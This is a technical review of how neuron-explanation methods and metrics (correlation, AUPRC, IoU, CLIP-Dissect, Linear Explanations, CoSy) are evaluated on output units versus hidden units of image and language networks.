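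The pass rule differs between the paper and its project page. In the paper, Oikarinen and colleagues apply the 90% requirement to averages over the settings, and five metrics meet it: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC, which measures how well the concept vector picks out the active inputs. They state on the project page that a metric must reach 90% in each setting. Only correlation and cosine similarity pass by that rule, because F1 and IoU each score 56.77% on the ResNet-18 output units and AUPRC scores 84.44% on the same units.

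### Where the layer4 labels came from

The "correct" explanation of each layer4 unit was the class or superclass label with the highest IoU. But IoU is one of the metrics being tested, so the test is circular for IoU and for F1, which always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU.

The circularity makes it nearly impossible for IoU to fail the test. Missing labels always lower IoU on average. Extra labels raise it only if IoU is smaller than the ratio of unlabelled active inputs to unlabelled inactive ones. That ratio is at most about 0.005 when the top 0.5% of activations count as active, and a label chosen for having the highest IoU will almost always score above that. The 100% results for IoU on layer4 therefore provide little evidence beyond what already follows from the formula.

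The choice of threshold also favours concepts of a certain size. On ImageNet's validation images, the top 0.5% contains 250 images and a class contains 50. A single class can therefore have an IoU of at most 50/250, or 0.2, even if all its images activate the unit strongly, while a superclass of five classes could reach 1. This favours broader labels whether or not they describe the unit better. A different threshold would produce different "correct" concepts for the same units.

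*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, has the same problem with a different metric. It uses the label with the highest correlation as the "ground truth" for a layer4 unit. This is harmless for the paper's purpose, which was to find out how many images raters must label to estimate a known correlation. But those labels should not be used as evidence that correlation is the best metric for hidden units, because they were chosen by correlation.

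Correlation's 100% on layer4 is less circular, because the labels were chosen using IoU. That selection still helped correlation's score by giving every unit a label that fits at least moderately well. The result therefore applies to hidden units that have a decent explanation among the ImageNet or Places365 labels, and it doesn't establish that such an explanation is correct.

### Ranking metrics on units with known concepts

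A metric can pass both tests and still be poor at telling right explanations from wrong ones. In their second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues measured this directly, with a score they call meta-AUPRC:

1. Take a set of units with known concepts, and a list of candidate explanations that includes the correct one for each unit.
2. Use the metric to score every pair of a unit and an explanation. With 1,000 units and 1,000 explanations, that makes a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct.
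3. Sort the pairs from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Go down the list, and at each correct pair note what share of the pairs so far are correct. The average of these shares is the meta-AUPRC.

If there are three correct pairs and the list begins correct, correct, wrong, correct, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and their average, the meta-AUPRC, is 0.92. A metric that ranks all the correct pairs first gets 1. Random scores would give about 0.001 on the million pairs.

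Explanations for all the units are ranked in one list, so their scores must be comparable between units. If one unit's activations are ten times as large as another's, its mean activation differences are ten times as large too, and its wrong explanations may outrank the other unit's correct one. This doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants the best explanation for each unit. Scores are easy to make comparable for output units because the softmax puts all their activations between 0 and 1, but nothing guarantees comparable scores for hidden units.

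Eight of the experiment's ten settings use output units, sometimes with added superclass units, and the other two use the bottleneck neurons and linear probes. The table gives the average of all ten settings and the results for six of them, all of which take their concept vectors from true labels.

| Metric | Vision transformer, 1,000 output units | With 400 superclass units | ResNet-18 output units | Bottleneck neurons | Linear probes | GPT-2 XL output units | Average of ten |
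|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.9998 | 0.9399 | 0.9693 | 0.8883 | 0.4683 | 0.9986 | 0.8765 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.9998 | 0.9037 | 0.9693 | 0.8985 | 0.4067 | 0.9985 | 0.8666 |
| AUPRC | 0.9989 | 0.8839 | 0.9640 | 0.6712 | 0.2981 | 0.9951 | 0.8406 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.9989 | 0.8759 | 0.9640 | 0.6386 | 0.2792 | 0.9875 | 0.8140 |
| Precision | 0.9989 | 0.8592 | 0.9640 | 0.6803 | 0.2095 | 0.9780 | 0.8039 |
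| Inverse AUC | 0.9415 | 0.8120 | 0.8927 | 0.8956 | 0.3745 | 0.8481 | 0.7569 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9994 | 0.1866 | 0.9590 | 0.7760 | 0.2432 | 0.9557 | 0.6952 |
| Recall | 0.9989 | 0.0832 | 0.9639 | 0.3958 | 0.1078 | 0.9951 | 0.6722 |

Inverse AUC is the score that INVERT uses to choose its labels.

### Why eight metrics tie

On the 1,000 output units of the vision transformer, eight metrics have the same score, 0.9989: recall, precision, F1 (with IoU), accuracy, two versions of balanced accuracy, WPMI and AUPRC. Recall and precision have opposite weaknesses, so it is strange that a test of metrics gives them the same score.

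This is partly a ceiling effect, since a score of 0.9989 leaves almost no room for a better metric to score higher. But a ceiling alone wouldn't produce ties to four decimal places. The formulas suggest an explanation. A is constant because the same fraction of images counts as active for every unit, and C is constant because every ImageNet class has the same number of validation images. Recall, precision, IoU, F1 and accuracy then depend only on B, and all rise with it. If they use the same threshold, they must rank the million pairs in the same order. A harder set of output units would therefore lower their scores without separating them. On the ResNet-18's output units, six of the eight tie again, at only 0.9640.

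Oikarinen and colleagues broke the tie by adding 400 superclass units, such as one for all dogs, to the final layer. The network has no such units, so they built them from groups of classes in WordNet. The paper doesn't give the formula for the units' activations, but adding up the softmax probabilities of the classes in each group would be the obvious choice. The added units make the test more like one on a hidden layer, because the concepts now vary in frequency and some contain others.

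Recall then drops from 0.9989 to 0.0832. "Animal" has the same recall for the sea lion unit as "sea lion" does, so the correct explanation ties with every broader category that contains it. We would get a score of 0.08 if each correct pair tied with about eleven wrong ones.

Mean activation difference drops from 0.9994 to 0.1866 because of the opposite error. The unit for all dogs is highly active on beagles, so "beagle" and every other breed score about as well for it as "dog". Precision has the same bias in principle but falls only to 0.8592. The threshold probably limits the drop, since the few images that count as active for the dog unit are spread over many breeds, and no single breed gets a high score.

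GPT-2 helps to separate the effects of frequency and nesting. Its 500 most common tokens vary widely in frequency, and accuracy falls to 0.8334 on the XL model. Recall still scores 0.9951, though, and no token contains another the way "animal" contains "dog". Someone who tested metrics only on the output units of language models could easily conclude that recall is an excellent metric. But hidden units can respond to anything from a breed of dog to animals in general, and the explanations people write for them vary in the same way.

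### Noisier units and noisier labels

Correlation ranks in the top three in all ten settings, but its score is lower on units that aren't output units. It gets 0.8883 on the bottleneck neurons and only 0.4683 on the linear probes. Many of the probes may be weak. Their accuracy is about 90%, which a probe for an attribute found in 10% of photographs could match by always predicting that the attribute is absent. The bird attributes also overlap. A bird with black wings often has other black parts, so wrong explanations can fit a unit quite well. Both problems are likely to be common in hidden layers.

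The order of the other metrics also changes. Inverse AUC ranks 15th on the vision transformer's 1,000 output units, second on the bottleneck neurons and third on the probes. AUPRC, third on average, is tenth on the bottleneck neurons. These changes fit the earlier derivation, because inverse AUC performs poorly on rare concepts and the bird attributes are fairly common. They also show that the middle of the ranking is a poor guide to how metrics will rank on a new kind of unit.

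The labels matter as much as the units. In three settings, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the true labels with predictions from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that estimates whether an image matches a text. Correlation's score on the 1,400 units of the vision transformer fell from 0.9399 to 0.7027, although the units were the same. AUPRC came first in all three of these settings, with correlation second each time:

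| Units, with SigLIP labels | AUPRC | Correlation | F1 and IoU | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 1,000 output units | 0.9866 | 0.9739 | 0.9477 | 0.8638 |
| With 400 superclass units | 0.7511 | 0.7027 | 0.6992 | 0.5758 |
| ResNet-18 output units | 0.8669 | 0.8326 | 0.7916 | 0.7623 |

This is probably closer to how researchers evaluate hidden units. A free-text explanation such as "people holding fish" has no labels in ImageNet, so the concept vector must come from a model or from human raters. Correlation's lead over AUPRC may therefore depend on having true labels, which are rarely available for the explanations people want to check.

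Errors by human raters can also distort correlation scores, especially for rare concepts. In the crowd study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, individual raters gave the wrong answer for about 13% of images. Suppose a unit detects an ImageNet class perfectly, and one such rater labels all 50,000 validation images. The rater would correctly label about 44 of the 50 images in the class but would also wrongly assign about 6,500 others to it. The correlation between the unit's activations and the rater's labels would be about 0.07 instead of 1. For a concept present in half the images, the same error rate would give a correlation of 0.74. The sanity checks can't reveal this problem because they start from true labels. It affects rare concepts in any layer, and it is why the crowd study combined several ratings for each image.

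### The case of cosine similarity

Cosine similarity ranks second on average and passes both sanity checks, but Oikarinen and colleagues do not include it among the four metrics they recommend on their conference poster: correlation, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Cosine similarity shows how a metric can do well because of a property of output units that hidden units may lack.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of the activation vector and the concept vector, divided by the product of their lengths. Correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each vector's mean. After the softmax, an ImageNet output unit is close to zero on most images and has a mean of about 0.001, so subtracting the means makes hardly any difference. The two metrics therefore both score 0.9998 on the vision transformer's 1,000 output units.

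Oikarinen and colleagues then added 1 to every activation of the bottleneck neurons. In the paper's table, this lowered the meta-AUPRC of cosine similarity from 0.8985 to 0.0443 and left the scores of correlation and all the other metrics unchanged. The paper's text instead gives a drop from 99.07% to 0.93%, which is similarly large.

When a unit has a constant background activation, its cosine similarity with a concept depends mostly on how common the concept is. For example, if a unit has an activation of 1 on 100 of 10,000 inputs and 0 on the rest, its correct explanation scores 1 and an unrelated concept present in half the inputs scores 0.07. Adding 1 to every activation lowers the correct explanation's score to 0.20 and raises the unrelated concept's score to 0.70.

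Such a constant need not affect the network's output, because a change to the next layer's bias terms can cancel it exactly. But many hidden units have a high average activation, especially those that follow a ReLU and are active on most inputs. We calculate that, for a fairly rare concept, adding extra labels lowers cosine similarity only if the unit is at least 2.4 times as active on inputs with the concept as on the others. Most of the layer4 units in the sanity checks must have met this condition, since cosine similarity fell for 97.84% and 99.79% of them. Hidden units elsewhere may not meet it, since in Leavitt and Morcos's ResNet-18, a unit with average selectivity was only about twice as active on its preferred class as on the rest.

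Cosine similarity can fail even on output units if the concept vector changes. It failed when Oikarinen and Weng tried it in CLIP-Dissect, where the concept vector contained CLIP's raw scores for how well each image matched a word, instead of zeros and ones, so every image got some score for every word. A constant offset in CLIP's scores would distort cosine similarity in the same way as one in the activations, and subtracting the means would remove both.

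### Which results should hold for hidden units

The conclusions about recall, precision and correlation are the safest. Extra labels can't lower recall on any unit, because they can't reduce the number of active inputs that have the label. Missing labels leave precision unchanged on average for any unit. Correlation falls by at least 29% in both tests. A researcher can rely on these facts in layer2 of a ResNet as much as in the output layer, although nobody has run the tests there. The case against accuracy is almost as strong, but it applies only when concepts are rare.

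F1, IoU and WPMI are usable on hidden units if their settings are right. The F1 result on the ResNet-18 shows that settings tuned on output units are a poor guide for hidden units. This is because an output benchmark with equally common classes gives almost no information about which threshold to choose.

The claim that correlation is the best metric has weaker support. It did well on every set of units in the second experiment, which is encouraging because the other metrics' results varied so much. But AUPRC did better than correlation whenever the labels came from a model, and all the units had been trained or built to match a human concept. Such a test has no single correct explanation for a unit that responds to both skiing and dogs.

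An experiment in *Beyond Top Activations* comes closer to testing correlation on ordinary hidden units. For each class in three other image collections, the researchers found the ResNet-50 layer4 unit whose explanation was most similar to the class name, then measured how well that unit detected the class. Better explanation methods should select units that detect the class better. The researchers compared four methods, including Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts.

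| Classes to detect | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Places365 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.692 |

The figures are AUCs, for which guessing gives 0.5. Linear Explanations had the highest correlation scores and also found the best detectors, though it led CLIP-Dissect by only 0.001 on Places365. Describe-and-Dissect had the lowest correlation scores of the four methods. It came last on two datasets and beat INVERT on the third. These results are useful support for correlation because they don't depend on knowing the correct explanations for hidden units. But the researchers didn't check whether F1 or AUPRC would have predicted detector performance better, and explanations that resemble class names have an advantage on this task.

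## Whether explanation methods are ranked alike on output and hidden units

On output units, CLIP-Dissect beats Network Dissection and MILAN. Researchers have since ranked these and several newer methods on hidden units, mostly by correlation. The output-unit and hidden-unit rankings agree fairly well when one method is clearly better than another and the hidden units come from the last hidden layer. They agree less in earlier layers, and methods with similar scores often swap ranks.

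### A crowd study of hidden units

*Beyond Top Activations* ranks methods by human judgement. The researchers took 100 random units from layer4 of ResNet-50 and 100 from layer 11 of ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, with both networks trained on ImageNet. They explained each unit with five methods. Three of them, INVERT, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), appeared in the output tests above. The fourth, Linear Explanations, fits a weighted sum of concepts to the unit's activations on all the images, though in this study it could use only one concept. The fifth, MAIA, is a language model agent that can look at the images that activate a unit most, generate new images and edit existing ones before it describes the unit.

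Raters saw an explanation with 15 images and selected those that contained the concept. Three raters judged each of 180 images per unit and explanation, and the researchers used these judgements to estimate the correlation over the whole dataset. They combined the three ratings of each image by using Bayes' rule to update a prior probability that the concept was present. The prior was either 5% for every image (the uniform prior) or SigLIP's estimate for each image.

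| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, but the size of its lead over CLIP-Dissect depends on the prior. On the transformer, the lead is 56% with the SigLIP prior and 9% with the uniform prior, and the smaller lead could easily be chance (p = 0.43). On ResNet-50, the lead with the uniform prior has a p-value of 0.06. Linear Explanations uses a SigLIP model to choose its concepts, so a SigLIP prior probably helps it. But part of the larger lead may be real, because the SigLIP prior gave more accurate estimates in a trial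 on units with known labels, with an expected error of about 20%, compared with about 25% for the uniform prior. The lead over the other three methods is statistically significant with either prior.

The researchers think Linear Explanations did best because it was the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of activations. They had expected DnD and MAIA, which rely on language models, to do better. Both methods use mainly the most activating images, so their descriptions are often too specific. The descriptions also vary more in quality from unit to unit. On its first run, MAIA gave no description for about 10 of the ResNet units and 20 of the transformer units. The study ran DnD with Llama 3.1 8B and MAIA with GPT-4o, both far weaker than current models, so the two methods might do better today.

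### How Linear Explanations describes a unit

Oikarinen and Weng designed Linear Explanations for units like neuron 136, whose strongest and weaker activations have different causes. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each concept is present in each image. One version of the method takes these values from dataset labels. The other uses SigLIP, after adjusting its scores to match ImageNet's labels.
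2. Fit a linear model that predicts the unit's activation from these probabilities, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.
3. Build a short explanation from the concepts with the largest weights. At each round, try ten of them and add the one that improves the prediction most. Stop at ten concepts, or when no addition raises the correlation by at least 0.02.

For one layer4 unit, the result was 2.45 × "decapod crustacean" + 1.30 × "wind instrument", plus a constant. CLIP-Dissect labelled the unit "lobster", which is correct but leaves out wind instruments.

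Oikarinen and Weng use simulation to score explanations without human raters. A second SigLIP model estimates how likely each concept in an explanation is to be present in images that the explanation method has not used. The weighted sum of these estimates is the simulated activation, and the score is its correlation with the real activation. An explanation with one concept is a sum with a single term, so the same procedure works for every method.

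Linear Explanations scored 0.241 on layer4 of ResNet-50 when limited to a single concept, and 0.377 when allowed more, using 4.7 on average. On the transformer, the score rose only from 0.297 to 0.349, with an average of 1.8 concepts. Many ResNet units evidently need more than one concept. Tests on output units can't show the advantage of using several concepts, because one class name fully describes each output unit.

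The best list of candidate concepts also differs between the two kinds of unit. On output units, CLIP-Dissect did far better with the 1,000 class names than with 20,000 common words. On layer4, Linear Explanations did worst with the class names alone (0.338), better with the 20,000 words (0.356), and best with a mixture of class names, Broden labels and nouns (0.377). Although these results come from different methods and scores, the reason for the reversal is fairly clear. The class names include the right answer for every output unit but not for many layer4 units. Someone who chose a list by testing it on output units would therefore choose the worst of the three for layer4.

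### How well two hidden layers agree

The rankings from the crowd study's two hidden layers differ considerably, which limits how well any output test could predict them both. With the SigLIP prior, INVERT came second on ResNet-50 and fourth on the transformer, while MAIA rose from last to third. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orderings of the five methods is only 0.5, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones.

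Some positions also changed when the researchers repeated the study on the same layer. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the 2025 version, Oikarinen and colleagues used two raters and 90 images per unit. On ResNet-50, the methods ranked in the order Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect, DnD, INVERT and MAIA. In the 2026 version, INVERT moved from fourth to second, while first and last place stayed the same. The order on the transformer did not change.

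The rankings on the two networks agree more closely in the automated evaluation, which used simulation to compare eight methods and choose five for the crowd study. Their rank correlation is 0.83. Some of this agreement comes from Network Dissection and MILAN, which ranked in the bottom two on both networks. These methods need activation maps, but the transformer units have only one activation per image, so the researchers copied that number to every position. They note that the methods are not meant to be used this way.

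If the methods in the middle of the ranking change order between two hidden layers, an output test can't predict their order in both. Output tests may still separate clearly better methods from clearly worse ones.

### The same methods on output units and layer4

Four methods have published scores on both the output units and the layer4 units of ResNet-50. The output scores compare each description with the class name, and the layer4 scores are simulated correlations from *Beyond Top Activations*.

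| Method | Output units, mpnet similarity | Output units, CLIP similarity | Layer4, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.526 | 0.790 | 0.190 |
| DnD | 0.46 | – | 0.153 |
| Network Dissection | 0.295 | 0.693 | 0.124 |
| MILAN | 0.279 | 0.708 | 0.092 |

The methods rank in the same order by mpnet similarity on output units as they do on layer4, which suggests that rankings carry over to hidden units. The evidence is limited, though, because CLIP-Dissect, Network Dissection and MILAN come from one comparison, and the orders of three methods would match by chance one time in six. Adding DnD lowers this to one in 24, but if CLIP-Dissect has only 3,000 candidate words, DnD overtakes it on output units and the orders no longer match.

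The order of the bottom two methods also depends on the similarity measure. In Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect paper, Network Dissection scores higher than MILAN on mpnet similarity but lower on CLIP similarity. So the output test doesn't give a single ranking to compare with the ranking on hidden units.

INVERT correctly named most output units of three ImageNet classifiers, while Network Dissection correctly named about 19%. INVERT also scored higher on the hidden units in layer4, with 0.187 to Network Dissection's 0.124.

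The sizes of the gaps give some further support for transfer. On the ImageNet network, CLIP-Dissect leads Network Dissection by a wide margin on both output units and layer4. On the ResNet-18 trained on scenes, its lead is small on both output units (0.70 to 0.67 in mpnet similarity) and layer4 (0.221 to 0.204 in correlation). The likely reason is that Network Dissection can use only Broden's labels, which suit scenes better than ImageNet's many animal species. An output test should reveal a weakness like this, which affects both layers.

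### Methods and judges from the same family

CLIP-Dissect gets its labels from CLIP, and the simulated scores on layer4 come from SigLIP, a similar model. If both models match a word to the same wrong images, a wrong label can get a high score. Oikarinen and Weng tested for this by replacing SigLIP with a CLIP model. The table gives the scores on layer4 of ResNet-50.

| Method | SigLIP judge | CLIP judge | Fall |
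|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.377 | 0.296 | 22% |
| Linear Explanations (labels) | 0.292 | 0.255 | 13% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.173 | 8% |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.100 | 19% |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.079 | 14% |

Replacing the SigLIP judge with a CLIP model did not change the order of the methods, but the sizes of the drops suggest that a method scores higher when the judge comes from the same model family as the one it uses. The SigLIP version of Linear Explanations dropped the most and CLIP-Dissect the least. The pattern was the same on the ResNet-18, where their scores fell by 28% and 12%, respectively.

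The crowd study excluded Network Dissection and MILAN because they had scored too low in the automated evaluation, so their ranking below CLIP-Dissect on layer4 is based mostly on scores from models similar to CLIP. Including them could have settled whether CLIP-Dissect's lead depends on the evaluator, since the study's uniform prior doesn't use SigLIP.

Oikarinen and Weng also scored the explanations by how useful they were for predicting the network's behaviour. They replaced a unit's activation with the simulated one and measured how much the loss changed on each image. A perfect simulation scores 1, and replacing the activation with its average scores 0. The order was again the same, with CLIP-Dissect at 0.022, Network Dissection at 0.017 and MILAN at 0.014. The two versions of Linear Explanations scored 0.043 and 0.073, so even the best method barely improves on using the average. Because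 SigLIP produced the simulated activations here too, this test is not an independent check on the judge.

### Earlier layers

Oikarinen and Weng also ran the simulation on earlier layers of both ResNets. These are the average correlations, with the SigLIP version of Linear Explanations in the last column.

| Layer | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
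| ResNet-50, layer1 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.067 | 0.231 |
| ResNet-50, layer2 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.053 | 0.218 |
| ResNet-50, layer3 | 0.079 | 0.077 | 0.105 | 0.265 |
| ResNet-50, layer4 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.187 | 0.377 |
| ResNet-18, layer1 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| ResNet-18, layer2 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.280 |
| ResNet-18, layer3 | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| ResNet-18, layer4 | 0.204 | 0.156 | 0.221 | 0.437 |

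On output units, CLIP-Dissect ranks first, Network Dissection second and MILAN third. This order holds in layer4 of both networks but in only three of the six earlier layers. MILAN ranks above Network Dissection in layer1 of both networks. In layer3 of the ResNet-18, the order is reversed, but the three scores are within 0.007 of one another. The standard errors for layer4 of that network are as large as 0.005, so the reversal could be due to chance.

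CLIP-Dissect still leads the other two in seven of the eight layers. An output test would therefore have been a good way to choose the best of the three methods, at least by this score, but it would not have reliably shown which of the other two was better.

The scores for layer1 and layer2 don't support the suggestion in *Beyond Top Activations* that Network Dissection might do better on lower layers. Network Dissection gets between 37% and 62% of CLIP-Dissect's score in those layers, compared with 66% in layer4 of ResNet-50 and 92% in layer4 of the ResNet-18. But the simulation gives each image a single number, whereas Network Dissection chooses its labels by where in the image a channel is active. A channel that responds to a small striped patch may have a low average activation, so the label "striped" would score badly even if it is right. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that this problem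 grows in lower layers. They suggest scoring parts of images separately, using Broden's pixel labels or a segmentation model. The ranking in early layers is uncertain until someone does this.

### CoSy: one score for output and hidden units

The comparisons so far use different scores for output and hidden units. CoSy can use the same scores for both because it needs no class name. Kopf and colleagues generate 50 images from each explanation with Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, and run them through the network along with ordinary photographs as controls. They report two scores, AUC and MAD. AUC is the probability that a generated image activates the unit more than a control photograph does, so chance is 0.5. MAD is the difference between the average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

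True class names scored far above random ones for the output units of three other networks, as they had for ResNet-18. MADs ranged from 6.5 to 13.1 for the true names and were near zero for the random ones. The method can therefore distinguish correct names from random ones, though this is easier than distinguishing "sea lion" from "seal".

Kopf and colleagues then compared three methods on 50 units from a late hidden layer of each of six networks. Each cell gives the AUC followed by the MAD.

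| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
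| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

CLIP-Dissect scores far higher than MILAN on all six networks, as it does on output units. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are much closer. INVERT has the higher AUC on four networks, but CLIP-Dissect has the higher MAD on five. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, which Kopf and colleagues point out may give it an advantage on that metric. Several of the differences are also too small to mean much with 50 units.

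DINO is an exception. It is trained without labels, so it has no class units on which to run the usual output test. On DINO, INVERT's AUC is 0.73, against 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect. INVERT can only choose among the dataset's labels, and hidden units may match those labels less well in a network that never learned them. If so, an output test would overrate INVERT for such networks, because the test can only be run on networks that did learn the labels.

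In a further experiment, Kopf and colleagues scored explanations for 50 units from each of layers 1 to 4 and the output layer of a ResNet-18. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect scored well in every layer and MILAN scored poorly, although all the methods did worse in lower layers. FALCON also scored poorly in layers 2 to 4, the only layers where they could apply it. Because the units come from one network and were scored the same way, this is the most direct evidence that a coarse ranking of methods transfers from output units to hidden units.

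However, CoSy has its own bias against descriptions that are hard to turn into images, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which MILAN often gives. A unit that does respond to white areas could fail the test because of the image generator. This matters most in early layers, where such descriptions are more likely to be right. CoSy also can't detect an explanation that is too narrow, because it generates images only of the concept in the explanation. For the hypothetical pets unit, images generated from "dog" would score as high as images generated from "pet".

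### Why 95% and 0.19 are hard to compare

CLIP-Dissect names 95% of ResNet-50's output units correctly, and its correlation on layer4 is 0.19. Accuracy and correlation measure different things, so this gap doesn't mean that its descriptions of hidden units are about five times worse. Even a correct class name can have a low correlation with its own output unit.

Correlation can be calculated from MAD. If a concept is present in a share p of the images, then

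correlation ≈ MAD × √(p(1 − p))

For an ImageNet class, p is 0.001 and the square root is about 0.032. The true class names had an average MAD of 6.46 on the ResNet-18's output units, which gives a correlation of about 0.20. For the vision transformer, the MAD of 13.12 gives 0.41. These figures may be slightly too high, because generated images activate output units a little more than photographs do. The figures probably describe activations before the softmax. The softmax would raise the correlation considerably by bringing the activation on most other images close to zero.

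So a correct name can get about the same correlation as CLIP-Dissect's labels on layer4, because the 99.9% of images outside the class also vary in how much they activate the unit, and the class name explains none of that variation. Accuracy does not measure this variation. Correlation also depends on how common the concept is. A MAD of 2 gives a correlation of 0.06 if the concept is in 0.1% of images, and 0.44 if it is in 5%.

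Even two scores for the same method on the same layer can look very different. On the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect has an AUC of 0.95 in CoSy and a correlation of 0.19 in the simulation. The AUC is high because images of the concept usually activate the unit, but the concept explains little of the unit's activity on other images, so the correlation is low.

CoSy's scores allow a rough comparison between output and hidden units. On the ResNet-18, the true names of output units have an AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46, while the best explanations of late hidden units have 0.93 and 3.85. On ViT-B/16, the AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.89 and the MAD from 13.12 to 1.67. Explanation quality seems lower on hidden units, but the drop looks slight in AUC and severe in MAD.

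A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the method did worse, either. Researchers usually evaluate a sparse autoencoder feature by writing a one-sentence explanation of it and testing how well a language model can predict activations from that explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such a score makes it difficult to separate the quality of the explanation from how interpretable the feature is. The same is true of layer4, where a correlation of 0.19 could come from a poor explanation of a simple unit or from the best possible short explanation of a complicated one.

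Oikarinen and Weng found some hidden transformer neurons with simulated correlations above 0.9, but none in the convolutional networks. Scores also depend on the type of unit, even within one block. In the last block of ViT-B/16, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.172 on the MLP neurons but 0.033 on individual coordinates of the residual stream. Oikarinen and Weng think this is because there is little to make the network's features line up with those coordinates, so a single coordinate is no more meaningful than a random direction. Scores on a benchmark that mixed the two types would depend mostly on how many of each it contained.

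Transformers also have dead neurons, which aren't active on any image. In ViT-B/16, 5% of the MLP neurons in the last block were dead, and leaving them out raised CLIP-Dissect's average from 0.172 to 0.181. In the larger ViT-L/16, all the neurons in the last block were dead, so no explanation method could have scored well on them. Deleting the block did not change the network's accuracy.

### The reliance on the last hidden layers

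Most of the evidence for transfer comes from hidden units next to the output. The crowd study used layer4 of ResNet-50 and the last block of a transformer. Kopf and colleagues compared late layers in six networks and examined earlier layers in only one. Oikarinen and Weng say they focus mostly on the second to last layer because it contains the network's highest-level features, which people reuse when they adapt a network to a new task. This layer is also convenient in a ResNet because the network averages each layer4 channel before passing it to the output units, so a method can treat the channel as a single number without losing anything that affects the output.

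These reasons are sensible, but the choice makes agreement with output units more likely. Layer4 units are the most class-selective hidden units in a ResNet, and their concepts are often animals or objects that appear in the same vocabularies as the class names. A method that is good at naming animals will therefore do well on both layer4 and the output layer. This advantage should shrink in layer2, where the correct description may be a texture, and the scores by layer suggest that it does.

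*Beyond Top Activations* suggests that methods based on language models might do better on sparse autoencoder features, which usually have a single meaning that is visible in their most activating inputs. DnD and MAIA lost to simpler methods on ordinary neurons partly because they concentrate on those inputs. If methods based on language models do perform better on sparse autoencoder features, the ranking there could be closer to the ranking on output units than to the one on layer4.

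## Units with known functions inside the network

Researchers can test interpretability methods on units with known functions without using output units. They can train a neuron in the middle of a network on a human label, write a unit's function themselves, or build a whole network around a known program. The easiest option is to take an ordinary hidden unit and treat the closest label in a dataset as correct. In general, the more certain researchers are of a unit's function, the less the unit resembles an ordinary hidden unit.

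### Neurons and probes trained on human labels

A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts from an image, then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Oikarinen and colleagues trained theirs on bird photographs, using code from Koh and colleagues, who introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A neuron for black wings in such a model is inside the network, and the predicted species depends on it.

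Each concept neuron has its own yes-or-no loss. Let z be the neuron's raw activation, y the label (1 if the bird has the attribute, otherwise 0) and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) the predicted probability. The loss is

−y log σ(z) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z))

and its derivative with respect to z is σ(z) − y. This has the same form as the derivative for an output unit, p_c − y_c. The main difference is that concept neurons don't compete, so the neurons for black wings and a yellow belly can both be fully active on the same bird. The derivative for an ordinary hidden unit contains no such label.

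Koh and colleagues also trained some models on both stages at once. A concept neuron is then trained both to match its label and, like a hidden unit, to help predict the species, so it may come to carry information about the species beyond what its label covers. Training the first stage separately avoids this.

Oikarinen and colleagues trained linear probes that are even closer to output units. They fitted one probe for each of the same 112 attributes to the final image vector of CLIP's frozen encoder, using the same yes-or-no loss and a validation set to decide when to stop training. Because this vector is the encoder's output, the probes amount to a new output layer with 112 labels.

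The accuracy figures, 96.75% for the bottleneck neurons and 89.76% for the probes, make the labels for both look more exact than they are. If an attribute appears in 10% of photographs and a unit's errors divide evenly between misses and false alarms, then at 96.75% accuracy about one in six of the photographs that activate the unit lack the attribute. At 89.76%, about half of them do, which makes the label a poor description of the probe, though it is still a good description of the neuron.

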